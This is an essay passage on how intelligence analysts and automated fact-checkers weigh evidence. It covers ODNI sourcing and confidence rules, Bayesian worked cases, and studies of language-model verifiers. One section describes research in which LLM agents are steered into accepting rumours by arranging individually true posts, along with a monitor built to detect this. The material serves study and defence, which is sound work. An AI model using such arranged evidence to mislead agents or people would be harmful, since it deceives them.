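Each source also needs a description of what affects its quality, such as its access to the events, its motives, its age, and whether anyone has checked it. For intelligence sources, the analyst takes this description from the original report and must state and explain any substantial change. Directive 206 doesn't cover applications for surveillance warrants, but the FBI's overstatement of Steele's record shows why such a rule is useful.

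Directive 206 comes closest to addressing independence with the source summary statement, a short passage on the strengths and weaknesses of all the sources together. It should identify the sources that matter most to the key judgements and those that are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting". The word "meaningfully" gives the analyst a reason to leave out reprints. But ODNI only "strongly encourages" these statements, whereas it requires the endnotes. An analyst could therefore follow the rules by citing four reports correctly, without mentioning that all four had the same origin.

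The preference for the most original source has a similar limit, because the most original source available to an analyst may still be second-hand. An American analyst following this rule in 2002 could have cited the Italian service's report on Niger as the most original source on file without seeing the forged contract behind it.

Two of the practical rules suit web searches well. If a source may change or disappear, as an online post can, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. If analysts have to publish urgently without full sourcing, they must reissue the product with the sourcing within 30 days.

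ODNI added a supplementary standard on open sources on 2 December 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*. Federal News Network reported that the new rules standardise how agencies cite public and commercial information, including services that use AI. Citing such a service correctly doesn't make it an evidence root.

### Assumptions, likelihood and confidence

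ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the text of Directive 203, requires analysts to distinguish between the underlying information, the assumptions they use to interpret it, and the judgements they reach. If an assumption is the "linchpin" of an argument or fills an important gap in the information, they must state it openly and explain how the judgement would be affected if the assumption were wrong. They must also assess plausible alternative explanations.

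This rule comes close to requiring analysts to write down the linking step. In the Prague case, the linchpin is the assumption that the cash came from the courier. An analyst who followed the rule would have to state that assumption, consider that the official might have sold a car, and add that the deposit is no evidence of a bribe without it. A long list of confirmed travel details would not satisfy the rule.

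Analysts must also explain how a major judgement differs from earlier ones and what new information or reasoning led to the change. Before the Iraq war, the wording of judgements about mobile laboratories grew firmer while the main source stayed the same. Under the present rule, analysts would have had to explain each firmer version.

The directive separates two kinds of uncertainty. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen. Confidence depends on the basis for that estimate, including the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic, and the analyst's understanding of the subject. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is about 50%. Someone handed a lopsided coin might also say 50%, but with low confidence, because a few tosses could change the estimate a lot.

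A judgement can therefore be likely but held with low confidence because its basis is weak. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse the two.

The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) makes the same distinction. Confidence reflects how sound and stable the basis for a probability is. Analysts rate it high, moderate or low after considering the information, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex or changeable the subject is. They also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from, what effect it has and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. For the Prague payment, they might write, "Only one unnamed informant alleges a payment. The hotel's camera recordings could confirm or contradict him."

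The two countries also tie their words to numbers, but not to the same ones.

| American term | Probability | British term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to below 50% |
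| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to below 100% |

An event with a 40% probability is "unlikely" in an American assessment and a "realistic possibility" in a British one. A retrieval agent that reads both could easily report that the two governments disagree. If both call an event "likely", the agent could also treat this as confirmation when one government had adopted the other's judgement.

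Neither scheme requires a separate rating for every step in an argument. Directive 203 applies to "major analytic judgments", and analysts decide which judgements are major. They could give a single confidence level to a judgement that combines a well-documented event with a guess about its purpose.

Checking whether analysts follow the standards is also difficult. ODNI evaluates hundreds of finished products from across the agencies. But when researchers asked trained people to assess analyses of hypothetical cases against the standards, individual assessors were unreliable, even after practice in applying the standards consistently. Combining several assessors' ratings gave good to excellent reliability, and the researchers recommended at least three assessors for each product. Assessors therefore need to be independent of each other, as analysts want their sources to be, because a copied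 rating adds no information.

### A building in Syria

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in eastern Syria. American intelligence officials assessed separately whether it was a nuclear reactor and whether it was part of a nuclear weapons programme. The two questions need different evidence, though they are easy to merge because a secret reactor sounds like a weapons programme.

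A reactor has a distinctive structure, so photographs of its core, records of its equipment or images of its cooling system could establish what the building was, even if nobody knew why Syria wanted it. To show that it was for weapons, analysts need evidence about its purpose, because countries also use reactors for research, medical isotopes and electricity. A reactor produces plutonium in its fuel, but someone still has to remove the fuel, separate the plutonium in a chemical plant and build a bomb.

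Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that the building is a reactor and thinks that, if so, there is a 60% chance it is for weapons. Better photographs of the core can raise only the first figure, as with better travel records in the Prague case.

Evidence about purpose can have a larger effect. Suppose images show that the site has no power lines. The analyst thinks this has a 95% probability if the reactor is for weapons and 30% if it is for something else. The likelihood ratio is about 3.2, so the probability that the reactor is for weapons rises from 60% to 83%. The missing power lines don't help show that the building is a reactor, since warehouses can lack them too, but they help show what a reactor is for.

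A search for the chemical plant could then change the figure again. If there is a weapons programme with such a plant, and the search has a 40% chance of finding it, the chance of finding nothing is 60%. If there is no programme, there is no plant, and the search will find nothing. Finding nothing therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.60, which lowers the probability from 83% to 74%. A more thorough search that found nothing would lower it further. A failure to find evidence means little until somebody has worked out how likely the search was to succeed.

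Rating each question separately lets a reader apply each new piece of evidence to the question it bears on. If "a Syrian nuclear weapons reactor" had a single rating, strong photographs of the core would tend to make the whole phrase look well supported.

### Money in Afghanistan

In June 2020 American newspapers reported that intelligence officials suspected Russia's military intelligence service of offering Afghan militants money to kill American and allied soldiers. The word "bounties" combines several claims, and officials assessed the evidence of money transfers and contacts separately from the claim that the money was for killings.

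| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What would still be unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Money went from Russian officers to a middleman. | Bank or courier records | What the money was for |
| The officers or the middleman had contact with militants. | Phone records, travel records, witnesses | What they discussed |
| The officers offered money for killings. | A message, or a participant's account | Whether any militant accepted |
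| A militant carried out an attack for the money. | A payment tied to a particular attack, or the attacker's account | How many other attacks had the same motive |

Investigators can use records to confirm the first two claims without knowing anything about a bounty. But a foreign service might also pay militants for information, protection or help against a common enemy, and even perfect bank records wouldn't rule out any of these reasons. As with the cash deposit in the Prague case, the records show that money moved, but investigators have to infer why.

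Transfers and contacts have some value as evidence. An offer of money would be harder to believe if no money had ever moved, so finding the transfers removes one objection. The transfers would be much stronger evidence if, for example, a payment of an agreed amount followed each attack and no payments came at other times. Checking for that pattern would test what the money was for, whereas a second bank's record of the same transfer would only confirm again that it took place.

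Investigators need to check separately whether the evidence for the third claim is independent. If two militants say under questioning that Russians offered bounties, each may have heard the offer himself, or both may have heard the same rumour from a commander. In the second case, the commander would be the nearest thing to a root, and investigators would need to ask how he knew.

The distinction matters for deciding how to respond. A commander can strengthen the protection of troops even if the probability of an offer is fairly small, because being wrong does little harm. To publicly accuse Russia of having soldiers killed, a government needs support for at least the third claim, and for the fourth if it says that soldiers died as a result. An answer to the question "Were there Russian bounties?" should therefore say which of these claims it addresses.

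### What a retrieval agent could record

An agent could apply the useful parts of these systems by keeping a record with an entry for each component fact, the linking step and the conclusion. Each entry would list the evidence roots, a probability, and a confidence level with a reason. In the Prague case, before the cleaner comes forward, the record might look like this, again with invented numbers:

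| Statement | Evidence roots | Probability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official flew to Prague. | Passenger list, conference programme | 99% | High |
| He stayed at the hotel. | Guest register | 99% | High |
| He dined with the developer. | Photograph | 99% | High |
| The courier had a room there. | Guest register | 99% | High |
| The official deposited cash. | His asset declaration | 99% | High |
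| Linking step: if all this is true, the courier paid him. | Informant | 30% | Low: one unnamed person, and other explanations for the cash |
| Conclusion: the official took the payment. | Informant | 29% | Low: depends on the linking step |

The last figure follows from the others. If the details are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.99^5, or about 95%. Suppose the probability of the payment is 30% if all five are true and 10% if at least one is false. Its overall probability is then 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 29%. The agent therefore has little to gain from more travel records and should look for someone else who knew about the money.

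Averaging the confidence column would be a mistake. Five "high" entries and two "low" ones might average out to "fairly high", but the conclusion can't be better supported than the step it depends on, unless it has support from elsewhere, such as the cleaner's testimony. The agent would enter that support as a new root for the conclusion itself.

The agent can also use the root list to find what to change when a source fails. Suppose the informant admits that he made up the payment. The agent searches for entries with "informant" as a root, which turns up the linking step and the conclusion, and revises both. The hotel stay keeps its 99% because the register never depended on him. If the agent had recorded only a final answer marked "high confidence", it would have had to start again, or might have kept the answer because most of the citations still worked.

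If a page gives no source, or cites another page that no longer exists, the agent should record the root as "unknown", much as an intelligence officer grades a source F or a report 6. It should also save the passage it relied on and the date, since web pages change.

The answer to the user can be much shorter than the record: "It is unlikely that the official took a payment in Prague. Confidence is low because the allegation comes from one unnamed informant. Documents confirm his trip and a later cash deposit, but not where the cash came from." The likelihood and the confidence are in separate sentences, as ODNI requires of its analysts. A reader who wants to know more about the payment can also see that another hotel record won't help.

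## True fragments and unsupported conclusions in language models

Automated fact-checkers split a language model's answer into small claims, look for evidence on each one, and combine the results into a verdict. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina et al., 2026) calls this "decompose-then-verify" and describes it as the dominant framework for checking long answers. The method is good at catching false details, but it tests the inference from those details to the conclusion only if that inference is one of the small claims. An answer made up entirely of true statements can therefore pass even though its conclusion has no support.

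### From separate facts to one verdict

Later systems built on a measure that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced. They asked language models for short biographies, broke each biography into "atomic facts" that carry one piece of information each, and looked for every fact in Wikipedia. The score of an answer y is

f(y) = (atomic facts in y that the source supports) / (all atomic facts in y).

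FActScore (2023) splits generated biographies into short individual facts and checks each one, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The score is the percentage of facts that are supported. ChatGPT scored 58%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 72%. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the paper also introduces an automated version, which came within 2% of the human scores.

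The formula gives every fact the same weight, as does *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version. This is reasonable for a biography, where a birthplace and a job title matter about equally. It works poorly for an answer that argues for something, because the conclusion then counts no more than a minor detail such as the name of a hotel.

A stricter rule accepts an answer only if every part passes. Zheng and Lee (2025), in *Reasoning-CV*, write it as

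V = v₁ ∧ v₂ ∧ … ∧ vₚ,

where ∧ means "and", and each v is true if the evidence supports that small claim. One failure is now enough to reject the whole answer, however many travel details pass.

A fact-checker that tests each claim in a text separately can miss a conclusion that the text only implies. Suppose a retrieval agent writes: "The official stayed at the same hotel as the developer's courier. A week later he deposited a large sum of cash." The fact-checker splits this into three claims: the official stayed at the hotel, the courier stayed there, and the official deposited the cash. All three are true, so the fact-checker rates the passage as true. Most readers will infer that the courier paid the official, but the fact-checker doesn't test that claim because the agent never wrote it.

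Checking an answer by splitting it into small claims works better for rejecting the answer than for accepting it. If each small claim follows from the answer, a single false one shows that the answer is wrong. To accept the answer, the fact-checker needs to know that all the claims are true and that together they imply everything the answer conveys. Splitting an answer can easily lose the words that connect its parts, such as "because", "after" or "from the courier".

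Magomere and colleagues' model identifies relations such as cause, time and attribution before it splits a sentence, then tries to preserve them in the smaller claims. It produced about 8 claims per input on average, against 23 for FActScore's method, and its verdicts scored 71.8 against 65.5 on a measure that gives equal weight to both possible verdicts. The relations may not explain the whole gain, because the researchers also trained the model to write claims that suited the verifier. The model reads each sentence with only two sentences on either side, so it may miss a connection that a reader draws across a long answer.

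Splitting can also add claims that don't matter. In an example from Zheng and Lee, GPT-4o split "Cristiano Ronaldo and his team lost in all their international matches" into two claims, one of which was that Ronaldo has a team. Averaging the two would give the false statement a score of 50%, because the irrelevant claim is true. Zheng and Lee had models reason through the whole claim instead. On claims that combine four pieces of evidence, FActScore's method was right 62% of the time, OpenAI's o1-preview 80%, and a small model they had trained 83%. The methods used different models, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from splitting.

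### The same facts in a different order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tests whether fact-checkers notice true statements rearranged to mislead. In its example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. The misleading version puts the outing before the violence, which it now seems to have provoked, so the reader blames Amy even though every event happened.

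The MontageLie test has 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, each with several reordered versions. It measures how often a fact-checker scores an accurate summary above a reordered one. Guessing would achieve 50%, and FActScore got 50.5%. It could hardly have done better, because it adds up the same facts in both versions, regardless of their order.

The same underlying model, GPT-4o mini, reached 64% when it judged each summary as a whole. That was the best result of the 17 evaluators, but it fell to 59% on the hardest versions, in which only 5–15% of event pairs were out of order.

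Zheng and colleagues then built a fact-checker that verifies both the events and their order, and it beat the existing fact-by-fact methods by more than 8%. This helps with connections that depend on order in time, but it would detect no error in the Prague case, because the deposit did come after the trip.

### Checking only the most prominent condition

Even when an answer states its conclusion openly, a model may not check all of it. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways to check a claim. A thorough checker accepts the claim only if the evidence supports every condition in it, while a hasty checker accepts it if the evidence supports the most prominent condition.

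Most test sets can't show whether a model checks every condition of a claim or only the most prominent one. Their false claims usually get something prominent wrong, such as a number or the direction of a trend, so a model that checks only the most prominent condition can reject them and get a high score.

Liu and colleagues wrote false claims on which the two checkers disagree. In these "compositionally infeasible" claims, the evidence supports the prominent condition but contradicts another, usually one that depends on how several facts fit together. For example, a chart shows one computer vision model well ahead of another at one noise level, and the false claim is that it keeps a similar lead across most noise levels. A checker who checks only that level will accept the claim, because the lead there is real.

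The researchers started with true claims about clinical trials, scientific tables and charts. For each claim, an AI model listed the facts in the evidence, the relations between those facts, and what the relations implied. It then changed one relation or implication but left the facts unchanged. One of the researchers checked the 685 altered claims and kept 583. Most of the discarded claims were ambiguous.

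All eight commercial models rejected these claims less often than ordinary false ones. The table shows the drop in percentage points and the share of true claims each model accepted, averaged over the three kinds of evidence.

| Model | Drop, clinical trials | Drop, tables | Drop, charts | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 71% |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.4 | 9.5 | 11.2 | 80% |
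| o4-mini | 14.2 | 11.0 | 24.4 | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.7 | 14.0 | 8.4 | 66% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.7 | 15.0 | 26.7 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3 | 8.0 | 14.5 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 11.7 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.4 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 65% |

Gemini 3.0 Flash, for example, rejected 87% of the ordinary false claims about charts but only 61% of the new ones. With about 200 claims of each kind, chance could explain a drop of two or three points but not the larger drops. Length doesn't explain them either, since rewriting ordinary false claims in a longer, more formal style made little difference.

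The Claude models had fairly small drops, but they also rejected about a third of the true claims (last column). Liu and colleagues attribute the Claude models' resilience to general caution rather than better reasoning. GPT-5.4 fits the same pattern. GPT-4o mini doesn't, because it rejected many true claims and still had large drops.

Larger models did better, but a gap remained. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, rejected 94% of ordinary false claims about clinical trials and 73% of the new ones. The study dates from April 2026, so later models may do better.

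### Supplying the facts and supplying their relations

A model could fail this test because it overlooks a relevant fact or because it doesn't see what the facts mean together. To separate these explanations, Liu and colleagues gave the models increasing help. They first added a list of the relevant facts to the original document, then statements of how those facts were related, and finally the correct interpretation.

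The list of facts did not reliably improve accuracy, which stayed level for clinical trials, rose slightly for tables and fell for charts. This suggests that the models hadn't simply overlooked the evidence. Adding the relations improved accuracy on all three. When the interpretation was added too, the models were nearly perfect on clinical trials and tables, but their accuracy on charts only returned to its original level.

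The near-perfect scores are the least informative result, since a model given the right interpretation only needs to compare it with the claim. The relations sometimes included the answer. One trial admitted only Japanese women, and the false claim was that it admitted women "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background". The relations listed for this trial included the fact that only Japanese women were eligible. So the experiment is stronger evidence that missing facts were not the problem than that the models reason well once given the relations.

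A tidier list of sources may therefore not be enough for a retrieval agent. In the Prague case, the agent could have all five component facts and still accept that the payment took place. A more useful note would be: "The deposit came a week after the trip, and no document shows where the cash came from."

### Why stricter instructions did not solve it

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to be thorough. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.0 Flash several sets of instructions. The most lenient instructions were to reject a claim only if the evidence contradicted it. The strictest were to list every part of the claim and reject the whole claim if any part lacked support.

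Stricter instructions made the model reject more false claims, but also more true ones. When the researchers plotted the share of true claims accepted against the share of false claims accepted, the results for all the instructions lay along one curve. The instructions changed how readily the model accepted claims, but not how well it distinguished true claims from false ones. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with no special instructions lay on the same curve.

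Training had a similar effect. When they trained a small Qwen3 model on examples of this kind, it mostly learned to reject more.

Strict instructions can still help. When GPT-4o mini checked its own answers to 200 competition mathematics problems, it correctly identified the mistake in 38 wrong answers with strict instructions and 30 without them. It also accepted fewer wrong answers, 42 instead of 56. Accepting fewer claims of both kinds is reasonable where a false accusation does more harm than a missed true one. But anyone who tests a stricter prompt only on unsupported conclusions will overestimate it, because a model that rejects everything would score perfectly on that test.

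### Rumours that fit the facts

Early news accounts leave more room for this mistake than a clinical trial report does, because they are incomplete and readers fill in the gaps. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents on 1,090 rumours about six events discussed on Twitter. For each rumour, the agents read posts that were individually true and together suggested the rumour without establishing it. Each agent wrote its own interpretation before seeing the rumour, then judged whether the posts supported the rumour. Every model did this five times for each rumour.

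| Model family | Share of judgements that accepted the rumour |
|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4.1: 66%; GPT-4.1 mini: 73%; GPT-4o: 77%; GPT-4o mini: 83%; GPT-4.1 nano: 86% |
| Claude | Haiku 4.5: 42%; Haiku 3.5: 77%; Haiku 3: 92% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3B: 55%; 7B: 67%; 14B: 72% |
| Small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 1.5B: 72%; 14B: 77%; 7B: 79% |

Twelve of the fourteen models accepted rumours more than 65% of the time. Each newer Claude model accepted fewer than the one before, but the larger Qwen models accepted more than the smaller ones. The most recent model tested, Claude Haiku 4.5, came out in October 2025, a year before the study. The results therefore show that the weakness was widespread among the models tested, but they don't show how common it is in the newest models.

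Some of the rumours were false, but others were unverified and may have been true, so accepting a rumour here did not necessarily mean believing something false. The mistake was to judge that the posts supported the rumours.

Asking the agents to reason step by step did not help in the two cases Hu and colleagues tested. On rumours about the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, acceptance rose from 68% to 71% in one model and from 75% to 82% in another. The extra steps can generate more arguments for an interpretation already present in the model's reasoning.

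### The "first victim"

One rumour about the *Charlie Hebdo* attack was that a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, was its first victim. The posts placed him at the scene near the start of the attack and later reported his death. The agent accepted the rumour in all five runs. In the example Hu and colleagues print, it had reported 92% confidence in its earlier interpretation.

The two facts are that he was there early and that he died. The conclusion that he died early assumes that someone who appears early in the account must also have died early. The posts did not give the order of the deaths, so he could have been there from the start and died after several other people.

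We can estimate how much the two facts should count. Suppose ten people died and, before reading anything about the order, we think each is equally likely to have been the first. The officer's chance is then 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. His death doesn't change this, because all ten died. If he was the first victim, he was almost certainly there when the attack began. Suppose half of the other victims were there too. His early presence then has a likelihood ratio of about 2 (1/0.5), which raises the odds to about 2 to 9 and the probability to about 18%.

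So the posts support the rumour a little, which may be why it seems natural. But more posts about his presence or his death would leave the probability at 18%. To raise the probability much further, the agent would need evidence about the order of events, such as a witness who saw that nobody else had been hurt when he was shot.

The agents made other connections in the same way. During a siege at a Sydney café, one post gave a count of 13 people and others mentioned hostages. The agent concluded that there were 13 hostages, assuming that everyone in the count was a hostage.

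### Majority votes and a judge

Hu and colleagues combined the five runs in two ways, which seems sensible if a single judgement is unreliable. A majority vote accepted between 60% and 75% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. Another model, which acted as a judge and was given the posts and all five written interpretations, accepted between 58% and 70%.

Voting works only if each voter is right more often than wrong. If each run has a 72% chance of accepting an unsupported rumour and the runs err independently, the chance that at least three of five accept it is 86%, so voting makes things worse. The runs had all read the same posts, and the actual votes accepted rumours at close to the rate for single runs, which suggests that the runs tended to make the same mistakes about the same rumours.

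When five agents running on the same model read the same posts and agree on an interpretation, their agreement does not amount to five independent sources of evidence. It shows that the model readily interprets the posts that way, and the model will repeat a confident but wrong interpretation just as consistently.

The judge had a better chance, because it could compare the interpretations with the posts. It sometimes overruled the vote, as when four of five runs accepted that the gunman in a 2014 shooting in Ottawa was a convert to Islam and the judge rejected the claim. But the judge was one of the small models that often accepted rumours, and it read five explanations before deciding. Hu and colleagues did not report results for a stronger judge, or for one that saw only the posts, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations misled it.

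### A monitor for direct support

Hu and colleagues also built a monitor that uses a language model to compare each post with the rumour. The model labels each post according to whether it would establish the rumour if accurate, merely suggests it, counts against it, or is irrelevant. In their example, the rumour is that an airport has closed. Posts about delayed flights and stranded passengers suggest a closure, but an accurate quotation from an official closure notice would establish it.

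The monitor then measures how strongly a set of n posts promotes the rumour:

promotion = (establishing posts + suggesting posts − opposing posts) / ⌈n/2⌉.

The brackets mean that half the number of posts is rounded up, and the monitor limits the result to between 0 and 1. It raises an alarm if promotion is at least 0.5 and no post establishes the rumour. Suppose four of the seven posts about Merabet suggest that he was the first victim and the other three are irrelevant. Half of seven rounds up to four, so promotion is 4/4, or 1. No post gives the order of the deaths, so the monitor raises an alarm.

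After an alarm, the agent received a warning and could answer "uncertain" as well as true or false. Hu and colleagues tested this on 158 rumours and 80 true claims, with posts arranged to promote both. Decisions improved in all four models, by 11 to 29 percentage points. When they replaced the real names with invented ones and generated new posts, the improvement was 6 to 14 points.

These gains look less impressive when compared with an agent that never accepts any claim. A decision was correct if the agent accepted a true claim or did not accept a rumour, so that agent would be right in 158 of 238 cases, or 66%. With the monitor and the invented names, the four models were right 68% to 77% of the time, and they did worse with the real names. Much of the improvement could have come from accepting fewer claims of every kind, as with the stricter instructions.

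The labels contain some information. The monitor found an establishing post for 39% of the true claims and 6% of the rumours. An agent that accepted a claim only when there was such a post would be right in about 75% of cases, which is better than always refusing, but it would still refuse 61% of the true claims.

The alarm is more useful for spotting posts that push the reader towards a conclusion. It went off for 91% of the arranged sets about rumours and 4% of ordinary posts about the same events in chronological order. It would make sense to treat an alarm as a reason to look for more evidence, not as a finding that the conclusion is false.

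### Scoring the evidence against the whole claim

Another remedy is to keep the small claims but return to the full claim before giving a verdict. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) use "warrant" for the cited text that is supposed to justify a verdict. The warrant gap is the difference between how often a fact-checker gives the right verdict and how often its cited text justifies that verdict. For example, a fact-checker can correctly judge a claim to be true but cite evidence about a different date.

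They identify several shortcuts that produce such verdicts. One is to find support for every part of a claim without checking that the parts fit together. Another is to build a patchwork, in which each document supports a different part and none describes the whole event. The claim about the Prague payment can be accepted through either shortcut. If a fact-checker asks who, where, when and what, the guest register gives the official and the hotel, the conference programme gives the month, and his asset declaration lists the cash. Every question has an answer, but none of these documents records that anybody paid him.

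Their method first finds an exact passage for each of these questions. It then checks the passages against the full claim and changes the verdict if they don't justify it. An additional program looks for patchworks and can overturn a verdict of "supported".

To measure the gap, they calculate

warranted share = (verdicts of "supported" whose cited text implies the claim) / (all verdicts of "supported").

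A separate language model decides whether the text implies the claim. The warranted share has to be read together with accuracy, because a fact-checker could get a high share by supporting only the easiest claims.

The gap was large in some of the small open models tested. On one set of claims with evidence from several documents, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave the right verdict 67% of the time, but only 30% of its "supported" verdicts had adequate evidence. With the new method, that share rose to 68%, but accuracy fell to 54%. Some of the lost verdicts had been right for bad reasons, but the method also missed claims that had good support.

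Much of the improvement from returning to the full claim only made up for accuracy lost by checking its parts separately. On short claims about Wikipedia articles, Qwen3-4B was right 88% of the time when it judged them directly and 65% when it answered the separate questions. Checking the passages against the full claim brought accuracy back to 85%, with a slightly higher warranted share than direct judgment. Across the combinations of model and test set where splitting reduced accuracy, this method recovered about half of the loss. Adding the program that looks for patchworks then raised the warranted share in 10 of 12 combinations and accuracy in 9.

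The measure seems sound for simple cases. Dey and Collomosse compared it with human judgements on 2,036 verdicts, and people agreed with 98% of its verdicts that the text justified the claim. The evidence was always one clean sentence, so the comparison shows little about how well the measure works when a conclusion depends on several documents.

Checks of this kind cannot use evidence that the earlier steps failed to find. The method also cannot handle a passage that supports the claim only because someone left out the context.

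The problem extends beyond these models. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking and related problems. They found that automated systems routinely produce justifications, but the field has no stated criterion for when a justification is correct. They propose that the evidence should logically imply the justification.

### Conclusions that rest on several facts

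An objection to that criterion, and to the monitor's requirement of a single sufficient post, is that people often reach sound conclusions from several facts, none of which would be enough alone. If an aircraft is at 11,000 metres at 10:00 and at 5,000 metres at 10:05, it has descended at an average of 1,200 metres a minute. Neither reading alone shows a descent, so the monitor would label both as suggestive and raise an alarm, although the conclusion is certain if the readings are accurate and come from the same aircraft.

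Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that a better monitor would list the premises a conclusion needs and find a source for each. They also point out that most of their claims concerned single facts, such as a number of deaths. That makes it reasonable to look for direct support, but it is a weak defence of the monitor, which found posts establishing only 40% of the true single-fact claims.

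Models can accept sound conclusions of this type. In invented worlds where the researchers knew every fact, three models accepted at least 96% of the conclusions that the posts established, including those that took several steps. But models also accept many conclusions that the facts don't establish. An agent needs a way to tell the two apart other than counting facts.

One way to check whether facts support a conclusion is to look for a situation in which the facts are all true and the conclusion is false. No such situation exists for the aircraft once the agent has confirmed that both readings are accurate and belong to the same flight. Merabet's case has an obvious one, since somebody else could have died before him. The Prague payment could have been for a car the official sold. The agent can then search for evidence that would confirm or rule out the alternative, such as a record of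 the sale, and should mention the alternative in its answer if it finds none.

Requiring the facts to imply the conclusion would still be too strict for most investigations. Several independent facts, like three independent witnesses, can together make a payment likely without proving that it happened. An agent that discarded these facts because none was sufficient alone would lose useful evidence. Agents should therefore report the probability of a conclusion instead of labeling it "supported" or "unsupported".

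An agent can add the linking step to its list of small claims. Besides the hotel stay and the deposit, it would have to check "the cash came from the courier", and the strict rule would reject the answer unless the agent found evidence for that claim. This works only if the agent also checks where the evidence comes from. Four news articles state outright that the courier paid the official, so the monitor would label them as establishing the payment and raise no warning, even though all four took the claim from the same informant.

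## Copied news reports counted as confirmation

Much real news spreads like the claim in the four Prague articles, because newspapers print agency stories, share articles with other papers in the same company and republish press releases. Metales and colleagues measured how common this copying is, tested whether language models mistake copies for confirmation, and tried removing the copies before giving a model the evidence.

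### One article in five

One study used a random sample of 200,000 English-language articles that 6,877 outlets had published between 2017 and 2019. A program split the opening of each article into overlapping five-word sequences. It linked two articles from different outlets if about 60% or more of their combined sequences appeared in both. It found a near-copy at another outlet for 37,705 articles, or 18.9%.

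The true share is probably higher. The sample held only about 28% of the archive, so the articles that matched many copies were missing, and the program doesn't detect rewritten stories. Most of the 12,243 chains of linked articles included only two outlets, but 165 included more than ten.

To find out why the articles matched, the researchers labelled 150 linked pairs with an AI assistant's help and themselves checked a sample of the labels. In 52 pairs both outlets carried the same news-agency story, in 40 they had the same owner, and in 22 they had licensed the same material, such as a column. Eight pairs reproduced a press release, and in one pair an aggregator had republished the other's article. The remaining 27 matched only because of standard text such as login pages. Removing that text before the comparison raised the share of correct matches from 82% to 97% and left the overall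 estimate at 18.9%.

A retrieval agent that looks only for agency credits could miss more than half of the copies. Two local papers with the same owner may print the same article under different names without telling readers that they share it.

### Claims about invented people

In the next experiment, language models judged whether claims were true. The researchers used 80 false claims about people who don't exist, such as where they were born, so the models couldn't know the answers from training. The reports carried the names of invented outlets. Without a report, no model accepted more than 1% of the claims. The table shows the share they accepted after reading reports.

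| Judge | One report | Three identical copies | Three rewordings | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

A model judging a claim should be no more likely to accept it after three copies of a report than after one. Llama 3.2 and phi4 failed this test badly. With three copies instead of one, 52 of Llama 3.2's 80 verdicts changed from false to true, and none changed from true to false. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted almost any single report, and the increase in claims accepted by Gemini 2.5 Pro was small enough to be chance.

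How a judge should treat the rewordings is less clear. Three differently worded reports from three outlets could be separate investigations or rewrites of one story, and the researchers didn't tell the judges which. When they added a note that the reports were rewrites, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell from 100% to 36%, but acceptance by the other three judges either fell only slightly or rose.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also overreacted to the note on identical copies. If three copies count as one source, it should have accepted about 64% of the claims, as it did after one report, but it accepted none. It also rejected true claims about invented people. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim rather than as information about how many sources there were. An incorrect note could therefore make an agent reject true news.

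The number of outlets mattered as well as the number of reports. When all three copies came from a single outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims and phi4 accepted 62%. More copies didn't always raise acceptance. With ten copies, it fell to 44% for Llama 3.2 and 50% for phi4, although some of phi4's drop came from answers that ran past the length limit before giving a verdict.

When phi4 could answer "unsure" as well as true or false, it still called 33% of the lies true after one report and 96% after three copies, so having to choose between true and false doesn't fully explain the judges' answers. Existing knowledge gave some protection, as phi4's acceptance of lies that contradicted well-known facts rose only from 7% with no report to 24% with three copies.

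### Do newer models count copies?

Llama 3.2 and phi4 are small models, and the Gemini 2.5 models date from 2025, so these results may not apply to current systems. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) ran a related test on 13 models, some much newer. Each scenario had two sources that disagreed about a fact. The researchers varied only whether the supporting evidence was independent and measured how much the models' choices changed.

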